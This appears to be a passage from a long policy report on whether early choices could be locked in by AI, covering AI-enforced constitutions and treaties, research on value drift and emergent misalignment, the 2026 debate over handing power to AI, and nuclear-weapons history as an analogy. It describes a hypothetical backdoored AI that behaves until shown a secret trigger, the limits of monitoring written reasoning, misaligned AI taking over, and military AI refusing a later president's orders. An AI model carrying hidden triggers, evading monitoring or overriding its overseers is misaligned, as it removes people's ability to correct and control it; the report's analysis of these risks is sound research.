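| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Dominance at first, and later the end of major inventions |
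| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or decline to stop it | Aligned AI in place of soldiers, and dominance over everyone else |

Foreign influence can be subtler than an invasion. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Without any other system to compare theirs with, they might have kept believing in it.

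New inventions can favour groups with particular values, as farming probably favoured groups that accepted hierarchy. But this matters only when the groups are fairly evenly matched, because a small advantage wouldn't help a powerless faction against an institution that already controlled nearly everything.

Rebellion has been a threat because, as David Hume remarked, rulers depend entirely on the opinion of the people they govern. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, warns in *These Parchment Barriers* that automation may end that dependence.

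To last a million years, an institution has to eliminate all four of these causes almost completely. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future, has estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Even removing three of the causes isn't enough. Suppose each of the four has a 1% chance per year of ending a government, so that the government lasts about 25 years on average. If AI removes three of them completely, the average rises to only about 100 years.

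### What is feasible and what is likely

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and dominance solid, but they are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, though they can't rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

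These figures are only about whether someone could build such an institution. For example, if there is a 60% chance that it is feasible, and a 10% chance that a group with enough power would then try, the chance of deliberate lock-in is at most 6%.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives several reasons why people might try to make an early choice permanent. Some past dictators wanted lasting influence, and almost any group with strong views has some reason to protect those views. People who disagree about everything else might still want to ensure that nobody ever uses a weapon that could end civilisation. AGI could also make society so rich that stability would cost little by comparison. Disagreement between the powers involved would probably be a bigger obstacle than expense.

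But perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goals they themselves couldn't change later. People who think for long enough might also end up agreeing about what is good, which would make the starting point matter much less. On the other hand, values might stabilise without anyone planning it if people stopped ageing, there were no major inventions left to make, and AI systems could pursue any goal equally well.

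### AI-enforced constitutions and treaties

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines a single dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It then either lets this AGI run the country or designs all its military and police AI to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places and occasionally reloads the original version to check whether the newer ones have changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

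The people living under such a constitution might never want to rebel. MacAskill expects most of the beings created after AGI to be AI systems, whose makers choose their preferences. Parents might eventually be able to choose some of their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects were certain to be loyal wouldn't need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, each generation could fix its moral opinions in the next, and moral progress might slow or stop.

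Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty. An ordinary treaty lasts only while both governments want to keep it or fear the consequences of breaking it. In MacAskill's version, all the military and police AI in both countries is built to enforce the treaty as one of its goals, so the army wouldn't obey a later president who ordered a breach. He thinks both sides might want some agreements like this, though not necessarily permanent ones, to avoid conflict or war. Finnveden and colleagues add that groups with different values could jointly design an AI that embodied a compromise between them.

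Verifying a treaty like this would require far more than counting weapons. Each country would have to know that the other had declared all of its military and police AI, that the systems in use were the ones inspectors had examined, and that those systems would enforce the treaty. A short cryptographic code computed from a model's weights can help with the second of these by showing that two copies are identical, but it can't show how they will behave.

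Testing alone can't establish how the AI systems will behave. A system could follow the treaty until someone showed it the prime factors of a particular, enormous number. Inspectors have no practical way to work out those factors, so they couldn't trigger the hidden behaviour in a test. They would have to find it by examining the system's internal workings, and MacAskill's proposal relies on future advances in interpretability, the study of those workings.

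Current methods are a long way from this. Developers can read the reasoning that a model writes out as it solves a problem. But Greg Brockman of OpenAI has said that reading this reasoning may become less useful as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A government would take a great risk if it trusted tools like these enough to give up the ability to override its own army.

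### The weak steps

Ball wrote in September 2026 that human experts can no longer guarantee, or soon won't be able to guarantee, that the most advanced AI won't do dangerous and unpredictable things, according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026). This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build an AGI-based institution soon, but a much weaker objection to the claim that someone could build one after decades of research. Long-run outcomes could also become fixed if alignment fails. Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI would then be more likely to rule the world than people would be to carry on as before.

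Interpreting an early choice would be hard even if alignment succeeds. A stored copy of James Madison, for example, would have to learn about the internet before he could rule on online surveillance, and what he learned might change his mind about other things. Someone would then have to decide whether his values had changed or he had applied his old values to new facts.

One test is to describe the better-informed copy's conclusion to an unaltered copy and see whether it objects. This would catch a lot of drift, but it would also block moral progress. If Norway's parliament had needed the approval of unaltered copies of the 1814 drafters, the clause excluding Jews might still be in the constitution. The founders could tell the institution to accept changes that come from reflection or democratic votes, but they would have to know in advance which kinds of change they wanted to allow.

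### Do trained values last?

Nobody has observed a trained model's values over decades, but researchers have tested what happens to them during further training and long use.

Further training can change a model's behaviour quickly. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained models to give incorrect advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance, and the models also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Training them on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse this. Such retraining would be as useful to someone who wanted to replace a model's original values as to an engineer who wanted to restore them.

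*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2025) found that models given further training tended to slip back towards the behaviour they first learned from huge collections of text, and that this tendency was stronger in larger models. The values that developers deliberately add late in training may therefore be the easiest to lose. If so, the people who write a model's rules have less lasting influence than they seem to, unless they retrain it regularly.

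Long use can also cause drift. In a 2025 report on goal drift, Arike and colleagues gave AI agents a goal and then pressured them to pursue a different one. All the agents drifted to some extent, but the best one, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues found that models moved away from their usual helpful character when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked the model about its own nature. Keeping one pattern of activity inside the model within its normal range reduced this drift.

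Resets already remove this second kind of drift, because current models usually keep the same weights between conversations and so start each one from the same state. Jackson Kernion of Anthropic describes them as "born anew in every context window" (the text a model can handle at one time) in Harvard Gazette's *Is there a philosopher in the house?* (2026). He also thinks AI would need a longer memory before it could outmatch people. An institution that wanted its systems to be both competent and stable would therefore have to choose how much they should remember.

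These experiments all used models much weaker than AGI, and none of the models was designed to keep the same values for a century. The results show that drift is a problem with current methods, but they are poor evidence about what a rich institution could achieve after decades of work on it.

The economist Robin Hanson has doubted for years that anyone could stop values from changing. In *On Value Drift* (2018), he points out that human values have changed enormously through history and argues that people should expect this to continue with or without AI. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he suggests that minds become less flexible with experience, much as old software becomes harder to modify. An institution that relied on old minds would therefore become worse at adapting, and repeatedly resetting them would erase what they had learned.

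Hanson also emphasises competition. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he describes settlers racing outwards through space. Those who spread fastest leave the most descendants, regardless of what the first settlers valued. *AGI and Lock-in* replies that each expedition could carry exact copies of the original values, along with rules for settling any differences when expeditions met.

This reply works only if one institution controls the expeditions from the start. If several powers are competing, they will all be under pressure to give up values that slow them down, and error correction does not reduce that pressure. Hanson's doubts are therefore much more serious for a country that locks in its constitution while competing with rivals than for a world government.

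### Who writes a model's constitution

A model constitution, such as Claude's, is the closest thing in use today to a stored specification of values. A small team can write one that affects many millions of conversations.

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, led the writing, with a handful of colleagues as main contributors. They also asked outside experts and Claude models for comments. The document gives priority to not undermining human oversight of AI, and Anthropic says it expects to keep revising it. OpenAI first published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in 2024 and has revised it several times.

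An AI company can revise its model's constitution without outside approval, so these documents are far easier to change than a national constitution. This makes early mistakes easier to correct, but a new chief executive could also rewrite a good constitution within months, and the next model would follow the new version. For now, the power to revise the document probably matters more than its first version.

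Earlier models may still influence later ones. If developers ask Claude to comment on a draft, or train its successors partly on text it wrote, some of Claude's values could carry over without anyone deciding they should.

The public has had a little input. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans write their own version of Claude's constitution. Anthropic trained an experimental model on it and later adopted one of its principles, on respect for disability rights, for Claude 3. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and changed parts of the Model Spec in response.

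Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* calls such exercises "dressed up 'market research'", because the company decides whether and how to use the answers. That fairly describes who holds the power, though getting one principle adopted is still more influence than most people have over the products they use. A company could answer the criticism by promising in advance to adopt whatever a representative group decided, within stated limits.

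### When models and users reinforce each other

Beliefs might also become locked in without anyone enforcing them. Models learn from what people write, people take advice from models, and developers train new models on what those people write next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop can leave a whole population confident in a false belief.

In one mathematical model, many people and an AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person takes a fresh, slightly inaccurate measurement in every round. The AI combines everyone's opinions and announces the result, which each person treats as independent evidence. But the result already includes their earlier opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

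Whether this does any harm depends on how much they trust each other. Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's stated opinion, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking a stated opinion as seriously as one's own. The group settles on a false value if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

and otherwise converges on the truth. With 100 people, an AI that gives each a weight of 0.05, and people who give the AI a weight of 0.1, the product is 0.5, and new measurements gradually correct early mistakes. If the AI's weight on each person rises to 0.2, the product is 2. The group's confidence then doubles about every two rounds, while the real evidence grows only by one measurement per person per round. Whatever the group happened to believe early on soon outweighs everything it learns later.

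With millions of users, the threshold looks very easy to cross. However, Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows, and that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions could work against the loop. I think the result also depends heavily on people not realising that the AI is repeating their own views to them.

The second test was a simulation with 100 agents, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. Each agent started with an opinion on one of four subjects taken from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline would be good for young people. Another copy of the model played an expert, but it only summarised the agents' opinions. The agents consulted the expert repeatedly and updated their views. In the run about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two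 groups, and nearly all had converged on one position after 200 rounds.

This shows that the loop can work through ordinary language, but the experiment's design made agreement likely. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the expert, and copies of one model are much more alike than 100 people are. The agents also had no friends, newspapers or experience of their own that could lead them to a different view.

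The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The variety of ideas in people's messages fell suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions, and stayed lower. That fits the hypothesis, though a new version may also attract different users or encourage different uses. In some cases variety increased over time, perhaps because people were finding more uses for the models. A fall in variety also doesn't show that people came to believe anything false, so the data support a loop much better than permanent lock-in.

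### The dispute over "handoverism"

An AI-enforced constitution would require people to hand over power, an idea critics call "handoverism". In the autumn of 2026, the AI companies argued publicly about whether any of them intended such a handover.

In a lecture at Harvard in October, Ball criticised what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that AI would take over the running of companies and governments. He said people shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The published version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, gives his own views and not necessarily the company's. In it he argues, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that competition could push people out of running companies.

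Sam Altman took a similar position in early November, writing that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should limit AI progress, as quoted in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He has also warned that people might give up control by accident and be unable to get it back, according to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*.

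On 25 November Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei believed people would and should safely hand over authority to AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, had publicly rejected the idea. Axios also mentioned an Anthropic slide from several years earlier that called the company's vision a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had repeatedly argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*.

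Amodei replied the same day. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that even if this were true, it would not justify giving up self-determination. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished this from letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. But he wants limits where automation would eliminate many jobs at once or let AI build its own successors. Earlier that month, Anthropic had said that it didn't expect Claude building its own successors to be safe without meaningful human supervision.

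He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026).

Five days later Altman and Brockman published an essay with a more specific proposal to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

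Amodei and Altman therefore say much the same thing about who should govern. The evidence that Anthropic wants something else comes from anonymous sources and an old slide. Thezvi confirms that Amodei's reply matches his earlier public statements.

thezvi's own criticism is that neither company has a workable plan for staying in control. He thinks the only alternative to a handover that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI at all. Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in charge with the help of AI that monitors other AI, accepts that this would require a cap on the rate of progress. In thezvi's account, he doesn't know a good way to set one. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon observed that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations have done well by giving more of themselves over to AI.

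OpenAI's proposed limit also wouldn't rule out an AI-enforced constitution, since the scenario in *AGI and Lock-in* requires only human-level AI. A government could stay within the limit and still replace its soldiers and police with AI systems. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing particular tasks has a similar gap, because guarding a building and arresting a suspect are particular tasks too. He has written at length against AI-driven tyranny, so he would presumably object to replacing soldiers and police this way. To rule it out, he would need a rule about who may automate the use of force as well as one about who may govern.

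## What happened to the first decisions about nuclear weapons

In 1945 American officials had to decide who could order the use of a weapon that no law mentioned. Over the next 25 years, a small number of people answered that question and several related ones. Enough time has passed to see which of their decisions lasted, so nuclear weapons are an obvious test case for claims about early decisions on AI.

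### Who can order an attack

On 25 July 1945 the US Army ordered its air commander in the Pacific to drop an atomic bomb on one of four Japanese cities, and to drop more as they became ready. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project to build the bomb, had written the order, and the secretary of war had approved it. President Harry Truman signed no order, and Groves later called his role "one of noninterference", as Knight-Boyle recounts in *All the King's Weapons* (2025).

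Truman took control of the use of atomic bombs on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week, and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, replied that its release needed "express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

This practice had no written policy behind it for three years. In early 1946 the general planning the new bomber force expected his orders to come from "a very high level — probably by the President", according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, published by President and the Bomb. In May 1948 the army secretary, Kenneth Royall, asked who had the authority. He thought the Joint Chiefs of Staff might act on their own initiative, or the government might reserve the decision for the president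 or another official.

The National Security Council answered in September with a policy paper, NSC-30. It left the decision to use the bomb to the president, to be made "when he considers such decision to be required". Its drafters deliberately did not say whether or when the United States would use the bomb, because they feared that any hint of restraint might encourage a Soviet attack.

Royall's question is good evidence that other arrangements were possible. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 required Britain and the United States to get each other's consent before using the bomb against a third country, which gave Britain a veto until the two governments annulled this requirement in 1948. When the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked Truman in 1950 for a written promise of consultation, Truman would say only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. The Soviet Union gave the power to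 use nuclear weapons to a committee, the Politburo.

The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that Truman's aversion to the bomb after Nagasaki set the precedent for presidential control, according to Thomas's introduction to an interview with Wellerstein. Another president would probably also have claimed the final say, since presidents command the armed forces, but he might not have refused so firmly to share it.

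Presidents may also have less discretion than their formal authority suggests. In *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, Allen (1948) warned that the public might force a reluctant president to use the bomb if it could save American lives. About 36,000 Americans died in the Korean War, which began two years later, but neither Truman nor his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, used the bomb.

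Eisenhower kept the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons but delegated some of it. In 1956 he gave air-defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. By 1959 certain commanders could order a nuclear response to a major attack if they had no time or means to reach him. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, standing orders provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them was responsible. President Lyndon Johnson revised those orders in October 1968. The last advance permission seems to have ended in 1992, after better communications had made it less necessary.

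The US president is still the only person who can order an American nuclear attack. The defence department reaffirmed this policy in 2024, though 61% of Americans in a poll published in 2023 were uncomfortable with it. Congress has never put the policy into a statute. In November 1950 Truman's White House claimed that "by law" only the president could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, but no such law existed.

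The rule has little legal basis, but it can last because it needs only the support of presidents, who gain power from it. A bill requiring someone else's consent would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress. The justification for the rule has since reversed. Truman wanted to stop generals from using the bomb too readily, while defenders of sole authority today mostly argue that the president must be able to respond within minutes. President Kennedy saw no logical reason for the arrangement and said of the president in 1962 that "history had given him this power."

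### Who keeps the weapons

Truman's other safeguard, civilian custody of nuclear weapons, lasted about fifteen years. In late 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers help run the atomic programme. Scientists who had worked on the bomb lobbied against it, and Truman switched his support to a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. McMahon's bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the production and custody of weapons to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

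Early bombs had no locks, so anyone with custody of one could set it off. In July 1948 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked Truman to give the armed forces custody. Truman refused, telling him he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

Truman himself made the first exception. In April 1951, during the Korean War, he authorised the transfer of a few complete bombs to the armed forces, which moved them to Guam. The armed forces never held more than nine complete bombs while he was president. In the same month, he dismissed General MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea. Wellerstein thinks Truman used the transfer to signal support for the military in exchange for removing MacArthur, according to a review published by the Society for U.S. Intellectual History.

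Eisenhower gave the military custody of far more weapons. By October 1954 the defence department had requested enough to hold about half the national stockpile. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, proposed that the commission keep custody of weapons even after sending them to bases, but the commission conceded on most of them. By 1960 a presidential directive had left less than 10% of the stockpile with the commission, according to a history attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*.

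A change in bomb design helped end civilian custody of nuclear weapons. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, which civilians could hold while the air force held the rest. The newer "sealed-pit" weapons had the core built in, so the two could no longer be held separately. Fear of a surprise attack also made it seem reckless to keep weapons from the people who would have to use them.

The Atomic Energy Act allowed the president to give weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it, so Eisenhower could undo civilian custody by directive, without Congress repealing anything. The purpose of civilian custody survived better than the rule itself, because from the 1960s electronic locks that open only with a code served part of that purpose.

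### Who may know

The Atomic Energy Act also created a category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power, unless the commission decided that publication would do no harm. This information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files, whereas most secrets exist because an official has classified a document.

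McMahon's original bill was more liberal and was meant to keep basic science open. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, senators rewrote the bill's section on information. Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data* (2021), describes how scientists, soldiers and politicians fought over the secrecy rules from the start.

The rewritten law also cut off Britain, which had helped build the bomb. The senators didn't know about the Quebec Agreement, because the government had kept it secret too. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and Congress restored close cooperation in 1958.

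The legal category for nuclear secrets still exists, though Congress loosened access in 1954 so that companies could build power stations, most of which used the navy's light-water reactor. The secrets themselves were kept for much less time. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had already passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949.

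In 1979 the US government got a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the government can ban people from publishing ideas they worked out themselves. The law behind the order has lasted partly because officials avoided a higher court's ruling on it.

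It is hard to say whether secrecy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Producing enriched uranium or plutonium has usually been a greater obstacle than designing a bomb, so secrecy about production methods probably did more to slow it than secrecy about bomb design.

### The plan for international control

In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, led a committee to work out an American position on international control. Its consultants, under David Lilienthal, included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who supplied many of the ideas. The Acheson–Lilienthal report came out in March.

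The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that a treaty relying on inspection alone would fail, because if countries could run their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to judge what each government intended to do with the material. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, and other countries would have warning before its owner built a bomb.

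Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. Acheson and Lilienthal feared this would make Soviet agreement impossible. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed instead that countries ban and destroy the weapons first.

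In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing without Soviet consent, and by May 1948 the commission had concluded that further negotiation at its level was useless.

A negotiator other than Baruch could easily have left out the clause on vetoes, but the plan would probably still have failed. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gives good reasons to think Stalin would have wanted one whatever the Americans offered. The Senate might also have refused to give up the American monopoly.

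The plan's failure still shaped later policy. NSC-30 said that the United States should limit its use of atomic weapons only to the extent that international control succeeded, and blamed the Soviet Union and its allies for blocking it. Truman's successors were therefore free to decide on the use of these weapons partly because the plan had collapsed. When governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, they adopted the approach the Acheson–Lilienthal report had warned against, in which countries run their own plants and inspectors check them.

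### The 1967 line

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which first tested in 1964, met that condition. Any other country that joins must do so as a non-nuclear state.

American and Soviet diplomats wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and presented identical drafts in August 1967. They could agree because President Johnson had dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear force, which Moscow feared would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. India wanted the existing nuclear powers to stop making nuclear weapons too, but the final treaty only obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

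Any cut-off date between late 1964 and May 1974, when India carried out its first test, would have given the same five countries. Setting a cut-off at all was the important decision, because it meant that no country could later earn recognition by building a bomb. The requirement for an explosion also mattered, because Israel probably had a crude device by mid-1967, according to the historian Avner Cohen, but had not openly tested one.

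The treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state has not changed, and the treaty has been permanent since 1995. The five recognised powers can block any amendment. But the definition has become less and less accurate. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel are outside the treaty, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

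Governments have also worked around the treaty's distinction between recognized nuclear powers and other countries. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted India from a ban on sales to countries that don't accept full inspections. This gave India much of the benefit of being a recognized nuclear power without any change to the treaty.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected. In 1963 Kennedy worried that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit the number, as did American security guarantees, which gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb.

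The members' support for the bargain looks weaker now. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* reports that their review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals had expired that February.

### Why nobody has used one since

None of these rules forbids a nuclear-armed state from using its weapons, yet nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), attributes this largely to a shared belief that using them first would be wrong. She traces that belief to protest movements, pressure from non-nuclear countries at the United Nations, and the revulsion of leaders such as Truman. In 1948 he told his advisers that the bomb was used to "wipe out women and children" and so they had to treat it differently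 from "rifles and cannon and ordinary things".

The rival explanation is deterrence, meaning that leaders held back because they feared retaliation. This fits the Soviet–American standoff well. Tannenwald's best evidence comes from wars against enemies without nuclear weapons, such as Vietnam and the 1991 war against Iraq, though a defender of deterrence can reply that North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies.

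Eisenhower's record also supports her. In 1953 he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they somehow had to destroy the taboo, and in 1956 he adopted a policy of integrating nuclear weapons with the rest of the arsenal. He still never used one, which suggests that opinion had already begun to constrain even a president who wanted to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon.

However, some of the restraint in using nuclear weapons had practical causes. Colin Powell, the top American military officer in 1991, wrote that a study he ordered had found that destroying a single Iraqi armoured division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Public opposition to nuclear use may also be weaker than the term "taboo" implies. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, nearly 60% of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear attack on Iranian civilians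 to avoid heavy American losses in a ground war.

The long record of non-use doesn't by itself show that the restraint is strong. If the chance of use had been 1% every year since 1945, there would still have been a 44% chance of 81 years without use. A constant 5% annual risk is much harder to believe, because the chance of 81 years without use would then have been only 1.6%.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

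Truman had the same reason for favouring the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike and civilian custody of the weapons, but only sole authority lasted. Later presidents gave up nothing by keeping it. Civilian custody slowed the armed forces down, and it depended on a feature of early bombs that engineers later removed. Monitoring an AI model's written reasoning also depends on a technical feature that could disappear, since it works only while models keep writing their reasoning down.

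The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is much weaker on ownership. Governments developed the bomb, and American law kept weapons material in government hands until 1964, so a president could move the whole stockpile by directive. The leading AI models belong to private companies that have investors, sell access to millions of customers and hire from each other. An official who wants to control AI has to regulate these companies, buy from them or take them over.

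An AI model is also far easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. Soviet spies had the Nagasaki design by the summer of 1945, but the Soviet Union needed four more years to produce the plutonium and test a bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it as soon as they have enough suitable chips.

Advanced chips are therefore the closest equivalent to uranium, and the American government restricts their sale to China. But unlike uranium, chips can be used remotely, because a company can rent chips in another country over the internet. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to limit this kind of access, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

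Civilian custody of nuclear weapons took about fourteen years to disappear, which gave the Atomic Energy Commission and the generals time for several rounds of argument. The lead among AI models has changed hands about every seven weeks, so an AI rule tied to a technical detail could become useless before a legislature had finished debating it. A rule that depends on who holds an office might last as long as the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike has.

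### Human control of nuclear weapons

A nuclear rule written specifically for AI dates from 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). It was the first time the two countries had said this together, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

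The Washington Times (2024) reported that five months before the agreement, an American official had said Beijing did not accept the American policy on AI and nuclear use. The change suggests that China's leaders had a real choice, though they gave up little by agreeing, since the statement includes no inspections or penalties.

Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) says the statement reduced fears that major powers might automate the decision to launch. But RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. Both countries have been exploring AI in the wider systems that warn of attacks and carry orders.

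The principle survived a change of American president. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, for informing the president's decisions and for carrying them out. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, all five recognised nuclear powers have made some such commitment, but as of July 2026 they had no agreed definitions and weren't discussing how to enforce it. InDepthNews reports that negotiators at the spring 2026 treaty review dropped language on AI in nuclear command from the draft after Russia opposed it.

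Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation. This is broader than the 2024 statement, but he didn't mention nuclear weapons specifically, and no written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency reported more vaguely that Xi had said the two countries should ensure that AI remains under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

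The US president's sole authority over nuclear weapons also began as an unwritten understanding, so the one between the US and China won't necessarily fail because it is unwritten. But Truman could enforce his order within his own government, whereas neither Trump nor Xi can check what the other's command systems do.

Even perfect compliance with a rule that a human be involved might not achieve much. Truman's part in the bombing of Hiroshima would have satisfied such a rule, because he knew about the plan and could have stopped it. A president with a few minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation could just as easily decide not to interfere. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

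## How AI institutions founded since 2015 have held up

Companies and governments wrote nearly all of their rules for advanced AI within the past eleven years, and they have already changed most of them. This record is far too short to show what will last for generations, but it does give some idea of who changes these rules and why.

### OpenAI's first two structures

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. They said it would develop AI for everyone's benefit, without needing to earn a return for investors. Its backers promised $1 billion but gave far less. Musk contributed $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

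Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, Musk proposed in early 2018 to take control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and kept it under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns above investors' caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

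The original structure had lasted three years and three months. It would probably have ended whoever won the 2018 quarrel, because both sides were willing to add a for-profit arm. Their dispute was about who would control the result.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. A majority could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote.

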